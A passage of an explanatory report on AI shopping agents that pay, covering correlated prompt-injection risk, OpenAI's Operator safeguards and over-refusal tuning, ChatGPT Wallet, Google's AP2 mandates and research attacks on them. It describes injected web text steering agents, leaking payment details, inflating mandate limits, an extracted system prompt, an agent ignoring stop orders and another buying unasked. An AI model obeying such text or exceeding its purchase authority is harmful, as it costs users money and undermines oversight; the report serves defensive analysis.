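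The archive leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login, so Google may have missed attacks in places where shopping agents also go. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because more capable agents are more valuable targets. Being able to pay without asking would also make agents more valuable targets. A hidden request for $5,000 would earn an attacker almost nothing if every agent asked its user before paying. If millions of agents could pay without asking, the same request might be profitable even if it fooled very few of them, and more people would have a reason to write one.

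### One hijacking a day, or 3,000

The total loss depends heavily on whether agents fail separately or together, as the following example illustrates. All of its figures are assumed. Suppose people give their agents 10 million tasks a day, each for a different user with $8,000 in an account, and nothing stops a hijacked agent from sending the money. The table compares an ordinary day with a day when a new and effective attack appears on a popular page.

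| | Ordinary day | Day of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share of tasks that meet a hostile page | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tasks that meet a hostile page | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share of those attacks that succeed | 1% | 30% |
| Accounts hijacked | 1 | 3,000 |
| Money exposed | $8,000 | $24 million |

The new attack reaches 100 times as many tasks and works 30 times as often, so one day of it exposes 3,000 times as much money as an ordinary day, or more than eight years' worth.

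If every task failed independently, a day like this would practically never happen. With an average of one hijacking a day, the number on any given day would closely follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare and unrelated events. The chance of exactly *k* hijackings would be about *e*^(−1)/*k*!, and the chance of ten or more in one day would be about 1 in 9 million, or once in 25,000 years. Thousands of hijackings in a day are possible only through correlated failure, in which one weakness makes many agents fail together.

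Averages hide this danger. If the new attack comes once in ten years, its $24 million adds about $6,600 a day over that period, raising the average daily exposure from $8,000 to about $14,600. A company that looked only at these averages might rank the new attack slightly below the ordinary ones and be unprepared for the day when 3,000 customers lost their savings. If it estimated the risk using only data from before the attack, it would miss about 45% of the average exposure.

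Even on the day of the new attack, a user who gives an agent one task faces only a 0.03% chance that the agent will be hijacked, but the developer can expect about 3,000 victims. It could therefore be reasonable for a developer to withhold a feature that most users would be willing to try.

Many real agents run on the same few models, so they could well fail together. Attackers may also share the text they inject. Sewani found signs that several sites had used the same injection template, and inferred that the attackers had organized tools. However, Help Net Security notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

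A weakness can also affect many models. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested whether a seller could steer shopping agents with a factual claim about a product's stock or its relation to other products. The claim contained no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions from strangers wouldn't necessarily help. The claim led agents to choose a more expensive product on all seventeen Google models tested, in three unrelated agent frameworks and in Google's own consumer assistant. Of two models from other companies, one resisted the attack, which succeeded against it only 1.2% of the time.

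The harm in that experiment was an overpriced purchase, which is much less serious than an emptied account. But the result suggests that switching models doesn't reliably remove a shared weakness, even when the models differ in price and ability. Using models from several companies might keep an attack from affecting every agent, if some of the models resist it. Louck and colleagues found, however, that company, price and capability didn't predict resistance, so a buyer would have trouble knowing which models to choose.

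Correlated attacks are easier to notice than isolated ones. A bank might overlook one unusual transfer, but 3,000 transfers to a small group of new recipients would stand out. Attackers can spread the money over more accounts, but they have to obtain those accounts first. A developer could also turn off payments for all its agents at once. If the hijackings in the example were spread evenly through the day, they would expose $1 million an hour, so stopping payments after two hours would limit the exposure to $2 million.

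Unlike a quick response, a limit set in advance doesn't depend on someone recognizing the attack while it is happening. If each agent had only a card with a total limit of $200, the 3,000 hijackings would expose at most $600,000, even if nobody noticed them until the next day.

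## What companies held back, and what they released instead

In January 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had delayed its first agent because it was still struggling with prompt injection. Landymore retells the report's example in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*. A user asks an agent to find and buy something online. The agent ends up on a malicious website, which tells it to forget its earlier instructions, log in to the user's email and steal credit card information.

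The theft in this example was hypothetical. But an OpenAI employee told The Information that agents were riskier than chatbots because they encounter more threats while browsing and can do far more damage once an attacker controls them.

Anthropic had already released an agent, and its "laissez faire" attitude surprised some OpenAI employees because Anthropic openly acknowledged the danger. Those employees worked for a rival, so they aren't neutral judges. Anthropic had advised developers to take "precautions to isolate Claude from sensitive data". That is reasonable advice for developers, who can run an agent on a separate machine with nothing valuable on it, but it is little use to someone who wants an agent to buy shoes with a real card. OpenAI gave developers similar advice in March 2025, when it offered them the model behind its own agent, although it limited access to a selected group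 and included some of its automatic safety checks.

OpenAI released that agent, Operator, on January 23, 2025, within weeks of the report about the delay. By then the company had found other ways to limit what it released.

### Four meanings of "withheld"

A company that withholds a feature may be doing any of four things:

- It can delay the product, so that nobody outside the company has it yet.
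- It can release the product but have it refuse a class of tasks, such as bank transfers.
- It can let the agent prepare a task but require the user's confirmation before the last step.
- It can limit access, for example to paying subscribers in one country.

Delays and limited access reduce the number of people at risk, but they don't make the agent any safer for those who have it. In the earlier example of an attack that hijacked 3,000 agents in a day, giving the feature to only one user in a hundred would have cut the expected number to about 30. Refusals and confirmations limit what the agent can do, so they protect every user, provided the agent follows them. A company that requires confirmation still lets the agent make purchases, but only with the user's approval.

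### Operator's rules at release

To write Operator's rules, OpenAI listed the tasks users might set and the actions each would involve. It then rated them by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo it. In one of its examples, buying the wrong pair of shoes would inconvenience and frustrate the user, so Operator had to check with the user before completing the purchase. OpenAI considered stock trading too risky and ruled it out altogether.

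| Task | What Operator had to do | Result in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event | Ask for confirmation | Asked in 92% of the cases that required it |
| Banking transactions and high-stakes decisions | Refuse | Refused in 94% of cases |
| Buying or selling stocks | Refuse | No separate figure |
| Working on email and other sensitive sites | Pause when the user stopped watching | No figure |

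Both percentages measure recall, which is how often the agent gave a certain response when the situation called for it. If 100 actions need the user's approval and the agent asks before 92 of them, its recall is 92%. Needless questions don't lower recall, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be too tedious to use.

OpenAI measured the confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories and reported an average, so the rate for purchases alone could have been higher or lower. It tested the refusals on artificially generated requests, which may be easier to recognize than real customers' requests for a transfer.

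OpenAI's written instructions to the model were more specific about when to ask. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, extracted them from the product, and Willison (2025) published parts of them in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. Operator had to ask before "the final step of any task with external side effects", such as submitting a purchase, but not before adding items to a cart, so it could search for the shoes and choose a pair without interrupting the user. The instructions also ruled out anything to do with alcohol, cigarettes or gambling, and the user had to take over when a website required proof that its visitor was human.

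Supervised use on sensitive sites, which OpenAI called watch mode, was more demanding. On an email site, for example, Operator paused as soon as the user became inactive or moved to another page, and continued only when the user came back. Someone who wanted it to find their shoe size in an old receipt had to watch it read the mailbox. This keeps the agent from doing much damage while the user is away, but it also gives up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

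OpenAI tuned Operator to refuse readily, knowing that it would also turn down some harmless requests. On a standard test where a higher score means fewer needless refusals, Operator scored 55%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the chat model it was built on. OpenAI also released Operator to a limited group first so that staff could closely monitor how people used it, which meant that Operator had now been subject to all four kinds of withholding.

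### What a 90% reduction leaves

OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, mainly the confirmations, reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. In its test without safeguards, 5 tasks in 100 ended in a serious error. At that rate, one million tasks would produce 50,000 serious errors, and a 90% reduction would leave 5,000. Because the test was small, the number left could plausibly be from 2,000 to 11,000. This calculation counts every serious error equally, but OpenAI may have given more weight to the worst ones.

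The estimate also assumes very attentive users. If Operator failed to ask in 8% of the cases where it should have, 4,000 of the 50,000 errors would go through without the user being asked. For only 5,000 errors to go through in total, users would have to catch 45,000 of the other 46,000, or about 98%. The table shows what happens if they catch fewer.

| Errors that users catch when asked | Errors without a question | Errors that users approve | Total left | Reduction |
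|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4,000 | 920 | 4,920 | 90% |
| 80% | 4,000 | 9,200 | 13,200 | 74% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 23,000 | 27,000 | 46% |

Refusals and watch mode would also stop some errors, so users might not have to be quite this good at catching them. But if users carelessly approve half of the mistaken requests, confirmation prevents less than half of the damage.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with a newer one. According to OpenAI (2025), the new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the required cases on the same test, and before every financial transaction. This is an improvement, but the perfect score on financial transactions leaves some doubt because the test is short. Its 607 tasks average about 30 per category. If 30 were financial transactions, a model that failed to ask nearly one time in ten would still have had a 5% chance of a perfect score on them.

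As the agent gets better at asking, more of the remaining risk depends on how the user answers.

### When approval doesn't protect the user

If one purchase in 100 is wrong, the user will approve 99 good ones for every bad one, and will probably learn that reading the details is a waste of time. Experiments on computer security warnings suggest that this happens quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues (2015) showed people the same warnings repeatedly while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling. Warnings that kept changing their appearance held people's attention better.

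The experiment tested warnings, and people may well look harder at a $180 charge than at a message from their browser. Still, the result is a reason to ask for confirmation rarely and only about things that matter. Operator's rule against asking about the cart was therefore sensible, though Willison remarked that Operator still asked for confirmation "a lot". Requiring a fingerprint instead of a click makes it harder for someone else to approve the payment, but the owner can give a fingerprint without reading anything.

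Even a careful user can approve the wrong purchase if the screen shows a wrong total, like the one Operator reported for the eggs. A confirmation is therefore more useful if the amount comes from the shop's checkout or the payment system rather than the agent's own summary. An accurate screen can still leave out important information. In the experiments by Louck and colleagues, a seller's claim steered agents toward a more expensive product. The user would have seen the correct product and price, with no sign that the agent had passed over a cheaper one.

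Confirmation before payment also doesn't prevent harm earlier in the task. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* describes an agent with access to a user's email that, after a successful attack, might look for bank statements there and share them with the attacker. The user isn't buying anything, so the agent never reaches a payment step. Confirmation wouldn't help in The Information's example either, where the user did want to buy something but the agent stole the card details before the payment step.

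Requiring an agent to ask before sending an email helps in some of these cases, but it doesn't stop the agent from leaking data by opening a web address. OpenAI checked the newer Operator for leaks of private data in nine scenarios and judged the remaining risk to be low. Nine scenarios are too few to show much about what a determined attacker might find. In its original assessment of Operator, the company described confirmations, refusals and watch mode as "speed bumps" for attackers, which seems fair.

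### ChatGPT agent and Atlas

OpenAI released its next agent, ChatGPT agent, on July 17, 2025. It combined Operator with Deep Research, a tool that reads many sources and writes a report on them. Lee (2025) found that the new agent still wasn't reliable enough for important tasks.

About 4 million paying subscribers, 11% of the total, used ChatGPT Agent each week at its peak around the launch, but that fell below 1 million within a few months, according to The Information. A person with knowledge of the project said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that uses a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that problems with speed, reliability and security didn't help. OpenAI then turned to more specialized agents, including Shopping Research, which was a step back from Operator in purchasing because it only compares and recommends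 products.

OpenAI also put an agent into its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch announcement contained little about how the company was dealing with prompt injection. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, then wrote a long post about it. The company had evidently decided to release the browser with the problem unsolved and keep improving its defenses.

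OpenAI's Atlas browser lasted less than a year. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the browser on August 9 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). The company kept offering agents that browse by moving those features to its desktop app and a Google Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026). ChatGPT's cloud browser still prompts the user for approval before making a payment.

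### The rise and fall of Instant Checkout

In September 2025, OpenAI tried a simpler way to sell things through ChatGPT. With Instant Checkout, a user could ask for a vase, look at the suggestions, confirm the shipping details and pay the merchant without leaving the chat. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) explains that merchants still handled delivery, returns and customer support. Etsy was among the first to join, and OpenAI planned to add merchants that use Shopify, which provides software for online shops.

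Like Operator, Instant Checkout allowed payment once the buyer confirmed the order, but it gave the agent far fewer chances to make a mistake. Operator had to navigate each shop's website by reading the screen. With Instant Checkout, the merchant was connected to ChatGPT and the buyer pressed the buy button.

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on March 4, 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson saying it was "transitioning to apps", meaning shoppers would pay through a retailer's own app or website. But later that month, TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reported that OpenAI's documentation still listed Instant Checkout as available to approved partners, so it may have survived in some form.

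OpenAI gave its official explanation on March 24 in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). It wrote that the first version had lacked the flexibility the company wanted to offer. Merchants would use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would focus on helping people find products.

The retailers were blunter. Etsy told Modern Retail that the feature hadn't brought many sales, and Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, called the results disappointing. The conversion rate, or share of shoppers who go on to buy, was about a third as high for products sold inside the chat as for those that required clicking through to Walmart. The two groups contained different products, which may explain part of the gap. Another explanation, according to Danker, is that customers who already had things in a Walmart cart didn't want to buy one more item separately and feared receiving five boxes instead of one.

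Few merchants took part. Shopify's president told an investor conference on March 3 that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. An executive at a large specialty retailer had told Modern Retail in October that the feature needed live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points and store pickup, but it never got them. Retailers also wanted to keep control of the sale. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the research firm Circana, argued that shops lose the chance to show customers anything else when a chatbot completes the purchase.

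Neither OpenAI nor these retailers mentioned hijacked agents or mistaken payments. In American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, the consultant Chris Jones listed fraud and liability alongside tax, product data and loyalty schemes as difficulties of connecting agents to thousands of merchants. Another consultant, Aaron McPherson, predicted that OpenAI wouldn't need such connections for long, because agents would soon be able to use the websites shops built for people.

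### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's next payment product, ChatGPT Wallet, largely followed that prediction. It lets an agent pay at the shop's existing checkout instead of bringing the checkout into the chat. OpenAI launched it on November 13, 2026, with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through dots, OpenAI's personal agents.

The user adds a card to the wallet once. When the agent has an order ready, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real number. In The Information's example, the attacker would have had no card details to take from the wallet, although an agent with access to email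 might still find some in emails.

ChatGPT Wallet also requires confirmation before it pays. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents the security check on every purchase as a selling point. OpenAI has initially limited access to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US who have an eligible card.

OpenAI sees the confirmation for every purchase as temporary. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company expects people eventually to hand purchases over to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, product categories or time periods. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) also says the goal is to give agents more control. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) had already described a deal in June that would eventually let agents pay without a manual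 checkout each time, with spending caps and lists of permitted merchants. OpenAI still chose to require confirmation for every purchase when it launched the wallet in November.

OpenAI limited the release partly to protect users, but it also said it wanted to learn from real use. Shops have to adapt too, because their websites may block agents by accident and their fraud filters may refuse purchases that users have approved. Other companies block agents on purpose. United Airlines announced two days before the launch that it would stop agents from booking tickets, and Constantin notes that Amazon prevents them from buying on its platform. That includes agents from OpenAI, in which Amazon had agreed in February to invest $50 billion.

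Many shoppers are also hesitant to let AI buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026), however, takes the success of Meta's agent, Muse, as a sign that people want agents to make purchases.

### Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Amazon

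Anthropic has been the most restrictive of the large developers, at least in its published policies. Its pages are inconsistent about whether Claude in Chrome may pay for purchases after confirmation or only fill a cart.

Google introduced its agentic checkout in the US in November 2025. The shopper picks a product and a target price, and Google tracks the price. When it falls to the target, Google asks the shopper to approve the details before completing the order on the shop's website. McPherson compared chatbots around the time OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout, and the only one he found that could handle purchases in the chat was Google's Gemini, which offered few merchants and a limited selection.

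The AI search company Perplexity has a similar feature, Instant Buy, in which the shopper approves the payment in the chat. EMARKETER's *How payment providers should react to OpenAI’s Instant Checkout walkback* suggested that Perplexity could use OpenAI's withdrawal to build the first widely used in-chat checkout.

In April 2025, Amazon began testing Buy for Me, an agent that orders products Amazon doesn't sell itself from other brands' websites. The agent places the order after the customer confirms the price, address and payment method on an Amazon page. Yet Amazon keeps other companies' agents off its own site, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes.

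The table compares these products. For Google, Perplexity and Amazon, it gives the design at launch.

| Product | Degree of purchasing | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Paying after confirmation | Asks before payment |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Paying after confirmation | Security check for every purchase, US Pro subscribers only |
| ChatGPT product search | Comparing products | The user pays at the merchant's checkout |
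| Claude in Chrome | Filling a cart or paying after confirmation | Anthropic's own pages differ |
| Google's agentic checkout | Paying after confirmation | Participating US merchants |
| Perplexity's Instant Buy | Paying after confirmation | Participating merchants |
| Amazon's Buy for Me | Paying after confirmation | Selected brands |
| Amazon's auto-buy | Paying within preset limits | Products on Amazon, at a price the customer sets |

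The exception is auto-buy, which Amazon added to its shopping assistant, Rufus, in November 2025. The customer sets a target price for a product, and Amazon buys it when the price falls to that level, without asking again. The customer then has a short time to cancel the order.

That makes it autonomous purchasing, though a narrow kind. It has advantages that an agent shopping all over the web lacks. The customer has already chosen the product, so the agent doesn't have to read strangers' web pages to decide what to buy, and a hostile page has little opportunity to change the order. Amazon also controls the checkout, holds the customer's card and address, and can cancel the order itself.

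## Spending limits and signed payment instructions

An agent that shops across the web has more to decide than Amazon's auto-buy, but it could still pay on its own if an external control limited how much money it could lose. Card issuers and brokers set such limits with capped cards and separate accounts. Google's signed payment instructions go further by letting a shop and a wallet check each purchase against terms the user approved in advance.

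### Capped cards and separate accounts

A card token is a substitute for the real card number. The issuer can make it valid for one purchase, one shop or a fixed total, and refuse everything else. A thief who copies a single-use number after the purchase can't spend anything with it. With a separate account, the agent can spend what the user puts in but can't reach the rest of the user's money. A list of permitted shops limits where the money can go, which makes it harder for a thief to receive it. A stop switch stops the agent from spending at all.

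Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage that also offers a credit card, announced two products that combine several of these measures. With one of them, Agentic Trading, the customer opens a separate account and connects an outside agent, which can trade only with the money in that account. The customer is notified of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap. But Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so a small deposit is probably the better protection.

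The second product gives the agent a virtual credit card with its own number. According to Robinhood's support page *Agentic Credit Card*, customers can approve every purchase or set a monthly limit, and they must set the limit if they turn approvals off. With approvals off, the agent buys on its own, and unlike Amazon's auto-buy, it isn't confined to one company's shop.

In one of Robinhood's examples, a customer tells the agent to buy a new sneaker when its price drops below $300. If the card's monthly limit is $1,000, Robinhood enforces that limit but not the $300 one, which is only an instruction to the agent. The agent can also read the virtual card's full number, so an attacker could copy it and spend up to the monthly limit elsewhere. Robinhood lists no setting for restricting the card to particular shops. An attacker has less to steal from ChatGPT Wallet, because the card network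 issues a number only after the user approves an order.

A Robinhood customer can delete the virtual card at any time. This works even if the agent ignores orders to stop, as Summer Yue's agent did. But deleting the card doesn't bring back money the agent has already spent.

According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Mastercard's Agent Pay lets only approved agents make card transactions. Approval can keep out an unknown program that poses as a customer's assistant, but it doesn't help if an attacker hijacks an approved agent, so limits on payments still matter. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, told a banking conference that corporate treasury systems already give programs limited, logged authority to move money. Ward expects consumer agents to need the same.

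### One purchase under AP2

A card limit caps the amount, but the issuer doesn't know what the user wanted to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, adds that information through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy or pay. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the record since.

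Suppose a user wants a particular pair of running shoes that is out of stock in their size, and wants an agent to buy them as soon as they appear. The shoes usually sell for $95, but the user will pay up to $150 in case only an expensive shop has them. Besides the agent, the purchase involves the shop, the shop's payment processor, a wallet (which AP2 calls the "credential provider") and the screen on which the user gives approval (the "trusted surface"). AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model for that screen. The steps below follow AP2's *Flow Examples*.

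1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits for a purchase that doesn't exist yet. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from which shops. The payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and with which card.
2. The trusted surface shows both mandates to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs them with the user's key or, in one variant, with the key of the company that provides the agent. The mandates include the agent's own public key, so another agent can't use them. The user can now leave.
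3. The agent finds the shoes and fills a cart. The shop signs a checkout, a record of the item and the $95 total.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates for this particular purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart.
5. The wallet receives the open and closed payment mandates. It checks the signatures, the amount and the recipient against the user's limits, and issues a payment token if everything matches.
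6. The shop receives the token and the checkout mandates. It checks that the checkout is the one it signed and that the order meets the user's conditions.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. It sends signed receipts to the agent and the wallet, and the shop sends the agent a signed receipt for the order.

If the user is present, the process is shorter. The user approves the finished cart, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates directly. A shop or wallet that can't resolve one of the user's conditions can also send the agent back to get this approval.

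AP2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to perform all the checks. A persuasive web page may influence the agent, but it can't change the result when the wallet checks a $2,000 payment against a $150 limit.

The limits can be very narrow. The sample in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* allows one specific sneaker from one shop, and the matching sample in AP2's *Payment Mandate* allows up to $200 and expires after an hour. But the documentation defines the maximum amount in cents, while one example gives it as 100.50, evidently in dollars. If the agent's developer and the wallet's developer use different units, a $150 limit could become $15,000 or $1.50.

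Repeated payments are a more serious weakness. If the wallet accepts the same open mandate repeatedly, a $150 maximum limits each payment but not the total. Under AP2, the agent is not supposed to reuse the mandate this way, but a hijacked agent may do so anyway. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* allows wallets and payment processors to reject these duplicates but doesn't require them to. A card with a total limit of $150 would cap the combined spending.

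### From version 0.1 to version 0.2

Version 0.1 of AP2 had three mandates. When the user was present, the shop drew up a Cart Mandate with the exact order, and the user signed it. An Intent Mandate was meant for when the user was absent, and could include the agent's restatement of the request in ordinary language. A Payment Mandate showed the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The specification described purchases by absent users but left full support for them to later versions.

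Google added that support in version 0.2, released in April 2026. That version replaced the three mandates with checkout and payment mandates, each in an open and a closed form, and specified how code should evaluate each limit. It also introduced defenses against replay, in which someone reuses an old mandate (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026).

Google donated its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (*We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The FIDO Alliance (2026) is now working on payment standards that draw on AP2 and on Verifiable Intent, which Google and Mastercard developed. Verifiable Intent keeps a tamper-proof log of what users authorized their agents to do, which helps settle disputes but doesn't prevent bad purchases.

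### Authorized and intended payments

A payment is authorized if it falls within the permission the user gave, and intended if it is what the user wanted. AP2's signatures and checks can establish that a payment was authorized but not that it was intended, because the agent chooses what to buy before it signs anything. If a seller has misled the agent by then, the agent will sign for the wrong purchase.

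AP2's security document assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". It treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits the user sets to cap the damage.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop, the AI company and the payment service may all have accurate records, but nothing in them connects the charge to the user's instruction. AP2 could prevent this purchase, because a user who only wanted a search wouldn't have signed a mandate to buy. AP2 helps much less when the user authorized a purchase and the agent made a bad one.

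The running shoes example shows the difference. The table is based on a mandate that lists the product and several approved shops, including a marketplace where other sellers offer their goods.

| What the agent tries to do | Result of the checks | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $2,000 to a thief | The wallet refuses, because the amount is too high and the recipient isn't on the list | $0 |
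| Buy the right shoes for $149 while another approved shop has them for $95 | Everything passes | $54 too much |
| Buy a counterfeit pair for $120 on the marketplace | Everything passes if the listing uses the right product number | $120, unless the user gets a refund |

The shop's signature on the checkout proves that the shop made the offer, but it doesn't prove that the shoes are genuine. Aviv and colleagues also point out that a marketplace can appear in the mandate as the merchant while a hidden seller supplies the goods.

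AP2's standard limits on what an agent may buy cover only the shop and the exact items. Developers can add other limits, but code must be able to check each one. For example, they could forbid paying more than 10% above the usual price, provided everyone agreed on where to look that price up. A rule against buying counterfeit shoes is much harder to write because the cart contains little evidence of whether the shoes are real.

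A lower limit would help against overpricing. With a $100 maximum, the wallet would block the $149 pair, but it would also block an honest $105 offer that the user would gladly have accepted. A payment the user intends can therefore be unauthorized, and blocking such payments makes the agent less useful.

Small losses can also add up. Suppose agents make a million purchases like this one, and sellers trick one agent in 100 into overpaying by $54. The users lose $540,000 in total, the same as from 270 thefts of $2,000. Few would notice, because they would still receive the shoes they asked for at a price they had said they would accept.

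### Tests of shopping agents that use AP2

Three groups of researchers have tested how far an agent can stray from the user's wishes while every signature remains valid. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent with AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten runs with ordinary product descriptions, its recommendations fitted the request. When they planted an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten runs, and in six the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences. In another ten runs, a dishonest user tried to obtain other customers' data and succeeded twice.

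The study was small and tested only one shopping task and one model. Two leaks in ten runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Debi and colleagues measured the ranking rather than completed purchases, and a user still had to approve the cart in this version of the process.

Louck and colleagues, who found that a seller's factual claim could steer agents toward a more expensive product, also ran larger tests on AP2 itself, using version 0.2's unmodified sample agent for purchases with the user present. The table shows what a dishonest seller's text could make the agent do.

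| Effect on the agent | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| It fetched another customer's payment details | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 trials |
| It produced a valid cart that differed from the listing | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| It chose a more expensive product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 trials |

These rates depend on how hard the attacker works. Louck and colleagues raised the first rate from 32% to 90% and the second from 14% to 56% by rewording the text over three rounds, without changing the model. The older model chose the more expensive product in 23.3% of trials, so upgrading to its successor made this problem worse. Google accepted the leak of payment details as a moderate-severity bug, but the attack still worked on the current sample when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

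A test of Google's consumer assistant suggests that existing filters miss the steering because they work only on what the user types, so they give a shopping agent little protection. The assistant rejected a seller's claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials when it read the same claim on a web page.

The sample agent in these tests put no limits in its mandates. Another AP2 sample agent, for use when the user is absent, sets a maximum amount and a list of permitted recipients. Louck and colleagues took the successful attacks from a further set on 27 models and checked which ones those limits would have stopped.

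| What the seller achieved | Stopped by the limits |
|---|---|
| Payment to a different recipient | All 634, by the list of recipients |
| A higher price for the same product | All 534, by a maximum equal to the original price |
| An extra item with no change in the total | None of 597 |
| A switch to a more expensive product | All 567 with a tight maximum, but not with a generous one |

This is good evidence for using limits, since the two that AP2 already offers would have stopped every payment to the wrong recipient. It also confirms the running-shoe example, where the limit prevents overpaying only if it is close to the right price.

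The mandate also has to keep the limit the user originally set. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claimed that the purchase might require authorization for up to $80, and the agent drafted a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who could receive the money. A second agent should have caught this, but a change to its instructions had made it too lenient. The user saw the higher limit, accepted the merchant's explanation and approved the mandate. The merchant then charged $80 for the $50 camera, and all the signatures were valid.

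The camera was one of five demonstrations. In another, an attacker got the agent to fall back to version 0.1 unnoticed, which removed the newer protection against replay. Aviv and colleagues had identified 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk, and the demonstrations covered all eight. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their work therefore shows that these failures are possible, but not how often they would occur or whether a card network's fraud checks would catch them.

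Their remedy for the camera case is to have the trusted surface display the exact maximum and refuse to sign if that maximum is higher than the user's own limit. This would work only if the surface gets the user's limit from the user, not the agent.

### A defense and the questions it adds

Louck and colleagues propose a defense called A-VIP, which mainly checks the purchase instead of trying to recognize dishonest text. The wallet uses the user's login to determine which account's payment details to provide, so the agent can't choose the account. Ordinary code then compares the cart with the listing the agent displayed and rejects an extra item, a changed price or a different recipient. In the tests, these checks blocked the theft of payment details and the altered carts without stopping any honest purchases. They ran on a laptop and didn't need a language model, so they should add little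 delay or expense.

The same checks rejected none of the 68 carts in which a seller had steered the agent to a more expensive product, because those carts matched the listing. To catch such cases, A-VIP asks the user to confirm when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request. All 68 carts would have triggered that prompt.

A-VIP can add a confirmation step for people who want the better product. Louck and colleagues tested it on 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It asked for confirmation in all 16 cases where the user hadn't stated a budget, and in none of the eight where the user had.

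Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. That seems too optimistic for the running shoes. The user has authorized up to $150, so A-VIP, as they describe it, wouldn't prompt the user about the $149 pair even though the agent could have bought the shoes for $95. If the user hadn't stated a budget, A-VIP would prompt them, but the purchase would wait for an answer and would no longer be autonomous. A-VIP also doesn't prompt the user about the cheapest product that fits the request, which could well be a counterfeit.

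The user could avoid most of these problems by specifying the exact shoes, a trusted shop and a maximum price close to the usual one. But then the user has to do much of the shopping before the agent starts, and the agent does little more than Amazon's auto-buy.

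## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

A payment can stay within every limit in a mandate and still be wrong. The loss could then fall on the user, a bank, the shop or the company that made the agent.

Suppose a user in the United States gives an agent a card for shopping and later finds a $900 charge for a laptop. There are four possible explanations:

- Hijacking: hidden text on a web page made the agent pay a thief who was posing as a shop.
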